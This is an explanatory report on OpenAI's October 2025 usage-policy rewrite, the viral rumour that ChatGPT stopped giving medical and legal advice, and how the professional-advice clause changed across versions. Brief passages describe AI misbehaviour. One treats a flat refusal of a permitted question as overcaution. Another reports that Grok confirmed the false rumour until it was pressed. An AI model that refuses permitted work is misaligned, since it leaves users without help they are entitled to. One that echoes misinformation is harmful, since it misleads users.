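# OpenAI's October 2025 usage-policy update and the confusion over ChatGPT medical advice

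## The policy page, the viral reports and OpenAI's reply

OpenAI's Usage Policies list what people and businesses may not do with its chatbot, ChatGPT, or the models behind it. A rewritten version took effect on 29 October 2025. One line concerned advice that only licensed professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, may give. Within days, social media posts and news sites reported that ChatGPT would stop giving medical and legal advice. OpenAI replied that the rule was not new and that ChatGPT responded as it had before.

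In a 2024 survey by KFF, a US health-policy research group, about one in six people said they asked ChatGPT for health advice at least once a month, according to Business Insider's *OpenAI Can Still Answer Your Health Questions* (2025).

### What the Usage Policies govern

The Usage Policies are rules for OpenAI's customers, who are bound by them through their contracts with the company. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) require individuals who use ChatGPT to comply with the policies, and OpenAI may suspend or close an account for a breach. (Residents of the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK have their own version of the contract.) Companies, and developers who build on OpenAI's models through its API, the interface that connects the models to other software, are covered by the *Business Terms*, which incorporate the same Usage Policies. Under OpenAI's *Service Terms*, people who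 build and share GPTs, which are customised versions of ChatGPT, must also ensure that what they build complies.

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2024), dated 11 December 2024, already included a warning about advice before this episode. Users agreed not to rely on ChatGPT's output "as a substitute for professional advice," and the 2026 terms keep that sentence. The warning puts the risk of trusting the output on the customer, whereas the Usage Policies limit what a customer may do with the service.

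Neither document is an instruction to the model. ChatGPT's answers depend on how OpenAI trained it, the standing instructions OpenAI supplies with each conversation, and safety filters. OpenAI describes the behavior it wants in a separate document, the Model Spec, which the Usage Policies page only links to. OpenAI can change the policy page or the model's behavior without changing the other. A rule for users also may not determine what ChatGPT answers. The Usage Policies forbid academic dishonesty, for instance, but ChatGPT cannot determine whether someone who asks for an essay on *Hamlet* will hand it in.

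### From the policy page to the headlines

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) introduces its list of prohibitions with the words "you cannot use our services for". The item that caused the confusion is "provision of tailored advice that requires a license", which OpenAI allows only with "appropriate involvement" by a licensed professional. The page gives law and medicine as examples but doesn't define "tailored" or "appropriate involvement". Tailored advice ordinarily means advice fitted to one person's case, as opposed to general information.

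This wording was public for about a month before it went viral. A copy of the page printed on 3 October 2025 survives on a documentation site of the software company Databricks. It already has the clause, the effective date of 29 October and a banner announcing a recent update. (The print date, 10/3/25, can't mean 10 March, because the page's footer lists GPT-5, which OpenAI released that August.) According to the changelog at the bottom, OpenAI rewrote the policies to create "a universal set of policies across OpenAI products and services"; until then it had kept separate rules for different products. The banner linked to a help page about the update, but that page now covers OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) instead.

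The story spread widely after NEXTA, a news channel with roots in the Belarusian opposition, announced on X that ChatGPT "will no longer give medical, legal or financial advice". The copy of the post embedded in a Pulse Nigeria (2025) article is dated Saturday 1 November 2025. This fits the account of the technology site KnowTechie, which says the claim spread "over the weekend". PPC Land, a marketing news site, wrongly dates the post to Monday 3 November.

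On 29 October, according to NEXTA, ChatGPT stopped giving specific guidance on treatment, legal issues and money, and became officially an "educational tool" and no longer a consultant. In parts of the post quoted by NE Herald, an Indian news site, NEXTA said the model could now only explain principles, outline general mechanisms and send people to a professional, and would no longer name medications or give dosages. NEXTA gave fear of lawsuits as the reason and said the new terms "spell that out clearly".

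The Usage Policies don't contain the phrase "educational tool" or mention dosages or naming drugs. The clause doesn't mention finance either, though the older wording did, but its two examples are not an exhaustive list. NEXTA took one line about what customers may do and added a description of a redesigned chatbot.

Other sites repeated the description. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Bans ChatGPT From Giving Medical, Legal or Financial Advice* credited NEXTA for the "educational tool" label and treated the rest as more or less settled. Pulse Nigeria added that OpenAI had introduced "stricter guardrails" and that a question such as how much insulin to take would now probably get a neutral or educational reply. It also said OpenAI had explained the change as a way to reduce liability, which is not the reason in the changelog. On 4 November, Digital Pakistan (2025) reported that OpenAI had announced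 a "sweeping change to ChatGPT's functionality".

By Monday morning, the prediction market Kalshi had posted the claim on X. Roth quotes the post in *No, ChatGPT hasn’t added a ban on giving legal and health advice*: "JUST IN: ChatGPT will no longer provide health or legal advice." One user replied, "I have no use for it anymore lol". The claim then spread to LinkedIn, Facebook and Instagram, and some posts included screenshots of queries that ChatGPT had supposedly blocked.

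### What OpenAI replied

Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's work on health AI, replied to Kalshi's post on the afternoon of Monday 3 November. His reply, quoted in the Indian newspaper *Free Press Journal* (Kanchwala, 2025), begins "Not true". He wrote that this was "not a new change to our terms", that the model's behavior "remains unchanged", and that ChatGPT "has never been a substitute for professional advice" but will continue to help people understand legal and health information. An OpenAI spokesperson gave Business Insider a nearly identical statement, which the Canadian broadcaster CTV News also received.

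The spokesperson's statement, as both outlets quote it, is nearly identical to Singhal's post but leaves out the sentence about model behavior. That sentence, which bears most directly on the viral claim, appears only in Singhal's post.

Most of the coverage combined separate claims, including the claim that the terms were new. Emma Roth of the technology site The Verge found that an earlier policy already barred "providing tailored legal, medical/health, or financial advice" without review by a qualified professional. The October update reworded the prohibition and put it in a new single list that applied across all of OpenAI's services. "Terms" is also imprecise, because the rule is in the Usage Policies and not in the Terms of Use.

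Comparing the policy pages cannot show whether the model's behaviour had changed. Singhal was well placed to know, but on 3 November the public had only Singhal's word that it had not, and some contradictory anecdotes. PPC Land found Reddit users who said that ChatGPT had refused to answer their questions and others who had got normal answers to similar ones.

The line about never having been a substitute for professionals repeats the warning in the Terms of Use and concerns how far people should trust ChatGPT. Somebody could agree with it and still get a detailed opinion from ChatGPT about their own rash, so it doesn't refute Kalshi's post, though it makes up most of what OpenAI told the press. It may even have helped the rumor spread, because a reader who sees OpenAI use the word "information" and avoid "advice" could easily conclude that ChatGPT now supplies only information. The contrast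 with OpenAI's marketing probably added to the confusion. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT will still offer medical and legal advice* notes that OpenAI had presented ChatGPT as a place to take health queries when it launched GPT-5.

### How a rule for users became a fact about ChatGPT

The misreading is partly due to grammar. In the Usage Policies, "you cannot use our services for" introduces a long list, and the line on professional advice comes well below it. Most people saw that line in a screenshot or quotation. Without the opening words, "provision of tailored advice" has no subject, so readers would naturally assume the chatbot is the one providing it.

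The summary line of The Post Millennial's *ChatGPT can no longer give health, legal advice* reads "Services provided by OpenAI are not used for", followed by the clause. It omits the "you", which turns a prohibition on customers into a description of the product. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, makes the same mistake in its title, *ChatGPT’s usage terms now forbid it from giving legal and medical advice*. The "it" refers to ChatGPT, but the terms don't forbid ChatGPT from doing anything because it is not a party to them.

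The word "advice" also caused some of the confusion. Black Dot Research's fact-check *Will ChatGPT stop providing health or legal advice?* attributes the confusion to this word and notes how vaguely the social media posts used it. In everyday speech, advice can be anything from a suggestion to drink tea for a cold to a prescription, but the clause covers only tailored advice of a kind that requires a license. Kalshi's post left out both qualifications.

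Readers who saw that the rule was about users still disagreed about which users it covered. David McSweeney, a search-engine consultant whose posts PPC Land reports, took it to mean that nobody should use a ChatGPT response as the basis for advising a third party. On that reading, a patient who asks about their own symptoms breaks no rule. Business Insider read the clause as covering people who "look to" ChatGPT for such advice, which would include the patient. The October 2025 text supports either reading, but I think McSweeney's is more natural if "provision" has its usual meaning of supplying something to somebody. His reading also better fits the clause in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which concerns tools that advise "others".

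Business Insider's correction partly repeated the error it was correcting. After accurately quoting the rule for users, it told readers that ChatGPT "just can't pretend to be your doctor" and cannot give in-depth medical guidance specific to one person. The rule doesn't support either claim about what the model is able or willing to do.

### Who checked, and who corrected

McSweeney was among the first to check the policies themselves. On 3 November he posted screenshots of an archived copy from March 2025, which already restricted tailored professional advice. The March wording was similar to the new one, though PPC Land calls it "identical". McSweeney traced the coverage to NEXTA: "literally one report that just kept getting parroted by all the other outlets". He also found that Grok, the chatbot on X, at first confirmed the false reports and changed its answer only when he pressed it on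 the details. Pedro Dias, another search specialist, deleted a post that had relied on what he called "a dubious news outlet".

The Decoder's *ChatGPT's behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same despite online rumors* also checked archived versions and the changelog, and found similar warnings in older policies that lacked the reference to a license. By 6 November, the fact-checking site Fact Crescendo had rated the claim misleading in *ChatGPT Did Not Stop Giving Health or Legal Advice* (2025), which drew on a Lifehacker article.

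Kalshi deleted its post after Business Insider's article appeared. CTV News rewrote its story to open with OpenAI's denial, but the web address still contains the original claim that OpenAI had updated its policies so that ChatGPT won't provide medical or legal advice. The original version had already spread to Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, where the link was posted under the title *OpenAI ends legal and medical advice on ChatGPT* around 5 November, judging by the plane-crash story listed near it. The submitter, randycupertino, commented that ChatGPT seemed to be giving out the same information with extra disclaimers. Another user had spent the previous evening asking it about their state's laws on reptiles. A later listing of the same submission, *OpenAI Clarifies ChatGPT Cannot Provide Tailored Legal or Medical Advice*, preserves CTV's replacement headline, which places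 the restriction on users, who "can't use service for tailored legal and medical advice".

OpenAI did not change the clause. A second printout of its *Usage policies* (2025), from 7 November, contains the same wording. The company did correct an error in the introduction, where the October copy referred to holding people accountable for "appropriate use" of its services.

In January 2026, after the correction, Fortune (2026) still reported that OpenAI had changed its policies in November "to walk back ChatGPT’s ability to give medical advice". The article's next paragraph quotes OpenAI's statement to Business Insider.

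## What each version of the policy said about professional advice

OpenAI had restricted professional advice since at least February 2023, and most people who corrected the viral reports argued that the rule was old. But OpenAI had since changed both the wording and who had to follow it. From January 2024 until October 2025, the restriction applied to developers and builders of shared GPTs, while the rules for people who only chatted with ChatGPT had no such clause.

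| Version | Who had to follow the clause | What OpenAI restricted | What made it acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | All users | "Telling someone that they have or do not have a certain health condition"; instructions for treating one; tailored legal or financial advice | Law and finance: review by a qualified person. Health: nothing |
| January 2024, API rules | Developers | Tailored legal, medical/health or financial advice | Review by a qualified professional, plus disclosure of the AI's role and limits |
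| January 2024, shared-GPT rules | Builders of shared GPTs | The same kinds of advice | Nothing |
| October 2025 | All users | "provision of tailored advice that requires a license", with law and medicine as examples | "appropriate involvement by a licensed professional" |
| November 2026 | People who build or offer AI tools | Tools that give others tailored advice of the kind that requires a license | The same involvement as in 2025 |

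### From one list to three

OpenAI's February 2023 list applied to everyone who used its models, and it was strictest about health. It allowed tailored legal advice if a lawyer reviewed it first. The health rule had no such exception, so as written it barred even a dermatologist from using the model to tell a patient that they had eczema. A separate rule required consumer-facing products in medicine, law and finance to include a notice that they used AI and an explanation of its limits.

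OpenAI's explanatory notes were milder than the list. In them, the company told users never to rely on its models for diagnosis or treatment "for serious medical conditions", because it had not fine-tuned them to provide medical information. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), a paper on how further training can undo a model's safeguards, quotes these notes. Its safety benchmark leaves out the legal and medical categories because OpenAI's models did not prevent those uses.

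On 10 January 2024 OpenAI split the list into universal rules, rules for developers using the API, and rules for people building shared GPTs. WiredWhite's website reproduces the four universal rules: obey the law, don't harm yourself or others, don't use output to harm others, and respect the safeguards. None of them mentions tailored advice. The closest is an example under the first rule, an instruction not to "engage in regulated activity without complying with applicable regulations". That would apply to someone who used ChatGPT to run an illegal medical practice, but would probably not apply to someone who asked it about a rash.

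OpenAI moved its existing restrictions on professional advice into the two specialized lists, not into the universal list as Bai (2024) described in *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs*. Developers could offer tailored advice if a qualified professional reviewed it and they disclosed the use of AI. Builders of shared GPTs could not offer it at all. *Towards Safer Chatbots* (Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues, 2025) likewise includes legal and medical advice among the activities that the shared-GPT rules prohibited. OpenAI may have been stricter with shared GPTs because they run inside ChatGPT, so a builder has no obvious way to have a doctor check an answer before the user sees it.

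### The October 2025 clause, word by word

When OpenAI put everybody back under one list in October 2025, it also rewrote the clause.

McSweeney reads the clause narrowly, as binding only people who advise somebody else, which fits the usual meaning of "provision". But someone can also use a service for the provision of something to themselves. When a school uses a caterer for the provision of lunch, the caterer provides the lunch. On this broad reading, a patient who uses ChatGPT to get advice has broken the rule, even though ChatGPT provides the advice.

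Law firms read the clause differently. Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* told clients that users could still ask the model for legal, medical and financial advice. KJK's *ChatGPT Restrictions Explained* (2025) opens by asking whether the reader has ever asked ChatGPT a legal or medical question, then reports that OpenAI has tightened the rules "on these types of requests". CTV News also read the clause broadly, but its quotation starts at "tailored" and so omits the word that most supports the narrow reading.

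The narrow reading is better because the exception for professionals makes little sense if the clause covers patients. Someone who wants to know whether a rash needs a doctor would have to involve a doctor before asking. The broad reading has some support, since the list also includes real-money gambling, which a person can do alone. OpenAI could have removed the ambiguity by adding two words.

"Tailored" is vaguer than OpenAI's 2023 wording. It is easy to recognize when someone is being told they have a certain condition, but advice can be more or less tailored. A description of ringworm is general, a diagnosis from a photo of one person's arm is tailored, and "a ring-shaped, itchy rash in a wrestler is often ringworm" is somewhere in between.

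The phrase "requires a license" narrowed the range of advice the policy covered. The 2024 rules covered "medical/health" advice, which could include suggestions that don't require a medical license, such as a sleep schedule or a running plan. The new wording also ties the clause to licensing law, which differs from place to place, and OpenAI did not specify which jurisdiction's law applies. Financial advice was dropped from the examples, but the clause still applies to it where the law requires a license.

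With this phrase, OpenAI moved closer to Meta and Google. According to *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), both companies prohibited the "unauthorized or unlicensed practice of any profession", while Anthropic, like OpenAI at the time, required a qualified professional to review advice in high-risk fields. OpenAI's 2025 clause combines the two approaches by covering advice that requires a license and allowing it if a professional takes part.

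The policy became less definite about what the professional has to do. The 2024 version required "review", which implies that somebody reads the advice. A developer on OpenAI's forum, in the thread *API usage policy*, asked how anyone could review private chat messages as they streamed to a user. The 2025 wording, "appropriate involvement", might avoid that problem, since a doctor who designs the questions, tests the system and checks a sample of answers is certainly involved. It is unclear whether that involvement would count as appropriate. OpenAI also became stricter about who the professional could be, by requiring a license. A retired physician who has given up their license may well be qualified to review a reply about a rash, but would no longer meet the requirement. Anthropic asked for a professional "in that field", while OpenAI did not write that the license must match the advice,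 though it presumably meant so.

The updated clause on professional advice dropped the requirement to disclose the use of AI. A business that passed off ChatGPT's work as a human doctor's could still violate the separate bans on deceit and impersonation.

### New, identical or unchanged?

The clause that viral posts presented as a new ban was new only for ordinary ChatGPT users, and a similar one had applied to them in 2023. On the narrow reading, it affected those who used ChatGPT to advise somebody else. For developers, it reworded a rule they had followed since January 2024. It relaxed the rule for builders of shared GPTs, because involving a licensed professional could now make acceptable what OpenAI had previously forbidden them outright.

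Reporters who corrected the rumor mostly missed that the API clause was a rule for developers. Roth mentions the three earlier lists and quotes the clause accurately, but presents it as the previous ChatGPT policy and concludes that "the rules are still the same".

The wording was probably not identical in March 2025, as PPC Land claimed it was. OpenAI's changelog has no entry between 29 January and 29 October 2025, so the March text should be the one that Roth quotes. That text has "qualified" where the new clause has "licensed" and "review" where the new one has "involvement", and it includes financial advice and the duty to disclose, which the new clause omits. The two have a similar purpose but differ in almost every operative word. Another difference is that the March policies came in separate lists, as McSweeney's own screenshots showed.

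The Decoder wrote both that earlier versions already contained the line about a license and that older policies lacked it. Both statements could be true, because OpenAI had posted the new text by 3 October. An archived copy from that month would therefore contain the license wording before it took effect. The Decoder also took the changelog as evidence that nothing about sensitive topics had changed. The changelog is weak evidence for this, since OpenAI's October entry is a single sentence about making the policies universal and doesn't mention the rewording of individual rules.

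Singhal's statement that this was "not a new change to our terms" is therefore only partly right. OpenAI had restricted tailored advice for years, but the October update rewrote the restriction and extended it to hundreds of millions of people it had not previously covered.

### The separate rule on high-stakes decisions

The October 2025 page has another rule further down that affects medicine. It prohibits "automation of high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review", and lists medical and legal among those areas. This rule covers decisions, unlike the professional-advice clause. A chatbot that tells a patient their mole looks harmless is giving advice, while software that uses that opinion to cancel the patient's appointment with a dermatologist is automating a decision. The safeguards also differ, because the rule on decisions requires human review but doesn't require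 the reviewer to have a license.

OpenAI's 2024 API list already included a rule on high-stakes automated decisions. *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025), OpenAI's guidance for a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on websites, shows what the rule covered shortly before the consolidation. The guidance, updated in July 2025, names eleven areas, including credit, housing, insurance and law enforcement. It does not list medicine or law, though "essential services" might have included hospitals. If the October update contained a new restriction on medicine, it is more likely to be in the rule on automated decisions than in the line that went viral.

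In November 2026 OpenAI changed "decisions" to "actions", which it defined to include transactions and submissions as well as decisions. The rule covers any action that can "materially affect" somebody's rights, safety or other important interests. The areas it lists are now examples instead of a fixed list. The new wording suits software that acts for people. An AI agent that submits an insurance claim for a patient's treatment may not have decided anything, but the submission could cost the patient money, and a human now has to review it if the stakes are high enough.

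### The November 2026 rewrite

OpenAI posted the latest version on 21 October 2026 and told customers in *We're updating our Usage Policies* that the old text would apply until 20 November. The notice lists clarified "requirements for high-stakes uses" among the changes, but neither it nor the changelog mentions professional advice. This was the second time in about a year that OpenAI had rewritten the professional-advice clause without announcing it.

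OpenAI now prohibits "building or offering AI tools that provide others with tailored advice" if giving such advice takes a license and no licensed professional is appropriately involved. In this wording, the tool provides the advice and other people receive it. A patient who asks ChatGPT about their own symptoms is not building a tool or offering one to anyone, so the rule can no longer be read as prohibiting the question.

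The rewrite is some evidence that OpenAI meant this all along, particularly if OpenAI counts the clause among the requirements it "clarified". But it isn't proof, because OpenAI may instead have narrowed the rule.

The new clause is narrower than either reading of the old one in at least one respect. Suppose an unlicensed consultant puts clients' legal problems to ChatGPT and pastes the answers into letters. Under the 2025 wording, this clearly counted as providing tailored advice. The 2026 clause doesn't seem to apply, because the consultant supplies letters, not an AI tool. The consultant could still be breaking the law on unauthorized practice, and therefore OpenAI's general ban on illicit activities.

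A second, entirely new sentence forbids customers to "state or imply" that the AI has professional credentials or authorization of its own. The sentence has no exception, so it applies even if the company has a doctor on staff. It is weaker than the 2024 disclosure duty because a company can comply by not mentioning credentials, without explaining the AI's limits. An app that introduces its chatbot as a board-certified dermatologist clearly breaches the rule, but it is uncertain whether "imply" also covers an app that only gives its chatbot a white coat and a stethoscope.

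The policy still does not define "tailored" or "appropriate involvement," and OpenAI dropped law and medicine as examples of advice that requires a license. It may also be unclear who counts as "others." A company that builds a benefits assistant for its employees is probably offering a tool to others, but it could argue that the tool is internal.

### One rash under four versions

Someone with an itchy red ring on their arm might ask ChatGPT what it is, or a friend might ask for them and pass on the answer. They might also use a symptom-checking app that a developer built on OpenAI's API, or write to a clinic where ChatGPT drafts replies and a licensed doctor reviews each one. The table gives the most plausible answer to whether the professional-advice clause forbids each use.

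| | February 2023 | January 2024 | October 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person asking about their own rash | Unclear | No | Probably not | No |
| Friend passing on the answer | Yes, read literally | No | Unclear | No |
| Symptom-checking app with no professional | Yes, if it names a condition | Yes, if the advice is tailored | Yes, if the advice is tailored and requires a license | Yes, on the same conditions |
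| Clinic whose doctor reviews each reply | Yes, read literally | No, if it discloses the AI | No | No |

The 2023 text was the version most likely to restrict the person with the rash. OpenAI did not allow its models to be used to tell "someone" that they had a condition, and that word includes the person asking. But the explanatory notes refer to providing diagnostic services, which sounds like a business rather than a person asking about their own rash.

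The friend is giving another person advice about one particular arm, so whether the 2025 policy allows it depends on what "requires a license" means. If the phrase covers the kind of advice doctors are trained to give, the friend needs a doctor's involvement. If it covers only advice that the friend could not lawfully give without a license, a free opinion between friends will usually be fine. The second reading is closer to the wording, but OpenAI never chose between them.

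Every version of the policy was plainly written to cover apps, and the forum thread gives one example of how OpenAI applied the 2024 rule. The developer who worried about reviewing chats had built an app in which the model acted as "an expert longevity doctor". The developer later reported that a disclaimer was not enough for OpenAI's legal team, which accepted the app on the condition that it gave only general information, made no health recommendations and stored no personal data. The app could therefore operate without a reviewer as long as it did not give tailored advice. Under the 2026 text, the developer would also have to reconsider calling the model a doctor. If the same product had been a shared GPT, adding a reviewer would not have helped until October 2025.

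The 2023 health line was odd in the clinic's case, because a doctor's review did nothing to satisfy it. From 2024, review and disclosure together were enough, and from October 2025 review alone was enough. The review should also satisfy the rule on high-stakes automation, as long as the system doesn't order treatment before the doctor has checked its output. But the clinic also has to consider OpenAI's Service Terms. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) quotes a line from them saying that OpenAI does not intend its services for "the diagnosis or treatment of any health condition". The next sentence of the terms makes customers responsible for following the law when they use the services in health care, so OpenAI evidently expects some customers to use them there.

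## Whether ChatGPT's answers changed

ChatGPT kept answering medical and legal questions after 29 October 2025. Singhal's stronger claim, that its behavior did not change, is plausible, but the public evidence is too limited to confirm it.

### What shapes an answer

OpenAI shapes ChatGPT's answers through training, standing instructions and safety filters. A developer's instructions and the user's settings and saved memories can also affect an answer. The Model Spec describes the behavior that the training aims to produce.

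ChatGPT doesn't always behave as the Model Spec describes. OpenAI explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it usually writes the Spec for behavior up to three months ahead of its current models, and that training can miss unusual cases or teach the wrong habits. The Spec is therefore good evidence of what OpenAI wanted in autumn 2025, but weaker evidence of the answers users received.

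OpenAI (2025) published a new version of the Spec on 27 October, two days before the new Usage Policies took effect. In the section "Provide information without giving regulated advice", OpenAI writes that the model should inform people about legal, medical and financial matters without giving "definitive advice that would be best given by a licensed professional". The model should also briefly say that it isn't a professional, recommend seeing one, or do both.

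In OpenAI's medical example, someone gets dizzy and can't see after standing up too quickly, and asks what is wrong. The approved answer explains that this is typically orthostatic hypotension, a sudden drop in blood pressure on standing. It lists common causes, suggests getting up slowly and recommends seeing a doctor if the dizziness is sudden, frequent or severe. OpenAI rejects the answer "You have orthostatic hypotension," which names the same condition but presents it as a diagnosis.

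OpenAI also rejects answers that are too cautious. When someone asks whether to buy shares in a company called Acme, OpenAI considers it a mistake for the model to decline and only list things to consider. The approved reply also declines, but it adds that most people do better with broad index funds and offers to look up analyst reports. By this standard, a flat refusal in November 2025 was a failure of the model. The approved reply begins "I can't give direct financial advice", so a screenshot cropped to that line would seem to show the ban described in the viral posts.

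This guidance doesn't seem to have been new. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe the October revision as mainly about mental health, emotional reliance on the chatbot and conflicting instructions. OpenAI doesn't mention regulated advice there or in its summaries of the next two revisions, in December 2025 and August 2026, although all three revisions included small edits that it didn't list.

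The Spec was stricter about mental health, where the model should avoid "providing diagnoses, or recommending specific treatments or medication". NEXTA claimed something fairly close to this about medicine in general.

OpenAI made the section on regulated advice a default that developers, but not ordinary users, can override. A company that builds on the API could instruct the model to give firm diagnoses, and as far as this section goes, the model should comply. The Usage Policies determine whether the company may do this. The professional-advice clause therefore matters most for developers, because they can override the default.

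### Spot checks, refusals and release notes

Journalists who tried ChatGPT after the update found that it still responded to legal and health requests. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025), published on 17 November, reports that ChatGPT would still draft a contract, but doesn't give the prompts. *Don't worry, ChatGPT can still answer your health questions*, a summary on the news aggregator Ground News, describes what looks like a reporter's test, in which ChatGPT suggested general remedies for a head cold and urged calling 911 in an emergency.

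These checks refute Kalshi's post, because a chatbot that drafts contracts still helps with law. They are much less useful for detecting a smaller change, since even the purely educational chatbot that NEXTA described could suggest general remedies for a cold. A better test would have been to ask how much ibuprofen to give a child of a specific weight, because a more restricted chatbot would probably answer differently.

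The reports of refusals are just as hard to interpret. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* reports that more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week. If each of them asked one question and ChatGPT refused one in a thousand, more than 230,000 people would get a refusal every week regardless of the policy, and the rumor gave them a reason to post about it.

Some people may have noticed a real change that had nothing to do with the Usage Policies. On 3 October OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-5 Instant, one of ChatGPT's main models at the time. OpenAI had trained the updated model to recognize signs of distress and direct people to crisis resources. Tom's Guide described the mental-health changes as separate from the policy and reported that OpenAI had worked on them with more than 170 experts. The update could have changed ChatGPT's answer to someone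 panicking about chest pain, but probably not its answer to a question about a lease. Singhal's statement is therefore most plausible if it means that the policy update had no effect on the model, since it would be wrong if it meant that nothing had changed all autumn.

The release notes list no new chat model in the three weeks after 29 October, which gives Singhal some support. The notes are incomplete, though, because they include the March 2026 retirement of the GPT-5.1 models but not their launch.

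OpenAI can also change ChatGPT's answers without releasing a new model. In January 2026 it altered ChatGPT's default personality by changing its standing instructions. The same month, it shortened the time its GPT-5.2 Thinking model spent on a question, in one setting by accident. OpenAI corrected the mistake on 4 February, and the notes list it under that date. OpenAI could have made a similar unannounced change to medical answers in October 2025, but there is no good evidence that it did.

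### A test that could have settled it

One answer from ChatGPT in November could not show whether its behavior had changed, mainly because there was no answer from before the update to compare it with. The same question can also get different answers because the model chooses its words partly at random. When two people ask the same question, ChatGPT may send it to different models, and the users' settings and memories will differ.

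A proper test would use several hundred fixed medical questions, some general and some about one person's case. Researchers would put each question to ChatGPT several times in the weeks before and after the update, using new accounts with memory turned off. Graders who didn't know the dates would record whether ChatGPT refused to answer, named a likely condition, gave a dose or recommended a professional. The researchers would also need questions on subjects the policy doesn't touch, such as how to repot a plant, to tell a change in medical answers from a general change in the model.

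If the refusal rate doubled from 2% to 4%, researchers would need about 1,100 independent answers from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. Someone relying on a few dozen Reddit posts could easily miss a change of that size, or see one that never happened.

Researchers can no longer run this test from the start, because OpenAI retired GPT-5 from ChatGPT in February 2026. Developers could still use the model through the API at the time, but API answers don't reflect ChatGPT's own instructions and filters. Researchers would have to rely on dated conversations that people happened to save, and people are more likely to save surprising ones.

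### The decline of medical disclaimers

Over the longer term, answers had become less cautious. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) measured how often models' answers included a disclaimer that the model was not a medical professional. The study used 500 medical questions from common internet searches, divided equally among symptoms and treatment, emergencies, medication safety, mental health and test results. It also used 500 each of mammograms, chest X-rays and images of skin conditions.

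Between 27 February and 12 April 2025, the researchers submitted each item three times to every model through the API. They included older models, so the years in their results refer to when each model came out.

Disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of answers to medical questions from 2022 models, 12.4% from 2023 models, 7.5% from 2024 models and 0.97% from 2025 models. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the rate also fell among OpenAI's models alone, to 16.5% for GPT-4, 14.7% for GPT-4 Turbo and zero for GPT-4.5. Even GPT-3.5 Turbo included disclaimers unevenly, in 80.7% of its answers on mental health but only 0.3% of those on medication safety, where a mistake can also do serious harm.

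For medical images, Sharma and colleagues report that the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure is hard to reconcile with their results for individual models. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gave a disclaimer for 68.8% of chest X-rays and more than a quarter of the other images, and a simple average of the four 2025 models is about 10%. OpenAI's own decline is still clear, since its rate for mammograms fell from 11.7% in the May 2024 version of GPT-4o to zero in the November version.

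These figures don't show that models stopped sending people to doctors, because the researchers counted statements such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice" but not recommendations to consult a physician. The dizziness answer that OpenAI approved in the Model Spec only recommends a doctor, so a model that always answered this way would be counted as giving no disclaimers.

The tests ended six months before the policy update, so they can't measure its effect. But they make the viral story less likely, because OpenAI would have had to reverse a years-long trend. It later moved further in the same direction. According to its March 2026 release notes, the improvements in GPT-5.3 Instant include fewer "unnecessary dead ends" and caveats.

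### ChatGPT Health

On 7 January 2026, about two months after the rumor, OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, which lets people connect their medical records and apps such as Apple Health and MyFitnessPal so that ChatGPT can use their data in its answers. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health to connect data from health apps, medical records*, OpenAI first offered it to a small group outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and only people in the US could connect medical records.

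Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health* reports that OpenAI opened the feature to users across the US in July. The company had found that more than 70% of the feature's early users still discussed their health in ordinary chats instead of the separate health space, so it let ChatGPT draw on connected records in any conversation. By default, ChatGPT asks permission first.

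In its launch post, OpenAI wrote that the feature is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". OpenAI suggested using it to understand test results, prepare for appointments, compare insurance or get advice on diet and exercise. Some of these uses fit easily within that limit. ChatGPT can, for example, put a doctor's note into plain language without diagnosing anything.

It works less well for symptoms. In the dizziness example, the approved answer mentions "certain medications" as a common cause. If ChatGPT had information showing that the person had started a blood pressure drug the week before, a good answer would point to that drug. Even if the answer called the drug only a possible cause, the person would have most of what they wanted from a diagnosis. Their next question would probably be whether to stop taking it, which is a question about treatment.

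OpenAI's own tests also involve clinical judgment, because deciding whether a patient needs emergency care (triage) depends on judging what might be wrong. At the July rollout, Ashley Alexander, its vice president of health products, told reporters that in the company's evaluations its latest models correctly recommended immediate emergency care more than 99% of the time and avoided recommending it unnecessarily 99% of the time. Fierce Healthcare also cites findings in *Nature Medicine* and the *BMJ* that chatbots sometimes give inaccurate, inconsistent or dangerous medical advice.

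The distinction therefore describes how OpenAI wants people to use the feature, but not every answer the feature can give. The answers are tailored in the ordinary sense, since that is the reason to connect medical records. Tailoring them doesn't breach the professional-advice clause, because the clause binds only OpenAI's customers.

### How OpenAI enforces the rule against builders

OpenAI has asked at least one outside developer to show more restraint than it later did. In the forum thread *API usage policy*, the developer of a longevity app describes approaching OpenAI's legal team when the app was becoming popular and the developer wanted to start charging for it. After sending OpenAI a link to the product, the developer had to change some of the marketing. The app also could not store personal data, whereas OpenAI later built a product around personal medical records. This is one person's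 account, and it doesn't show how OpenAI treats developers who never ask.

OpenAI has since begun trying to attract medical developers. According to its *Changelog*, on 24 November 2026 it released versions of several models set up for clinical questions, with web searches limited to a dedicated index of medical sources. The professional-advice clause still applies to anyone who builds on these models.

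OpenAI has more direct control over shared GPTs because it hosts them. It runs automated and manual checks before listing them in the GPT Store, its public catalog, and can later remove them from public view. In a forum thread from around early 2024, *Custom GPT's under review because of violaions*, builders complained that OpenAI had delisted their GPTs without telling them which rule they had broken. They could appeal, and one builder could still use a delisted GPT privately in the meantime.

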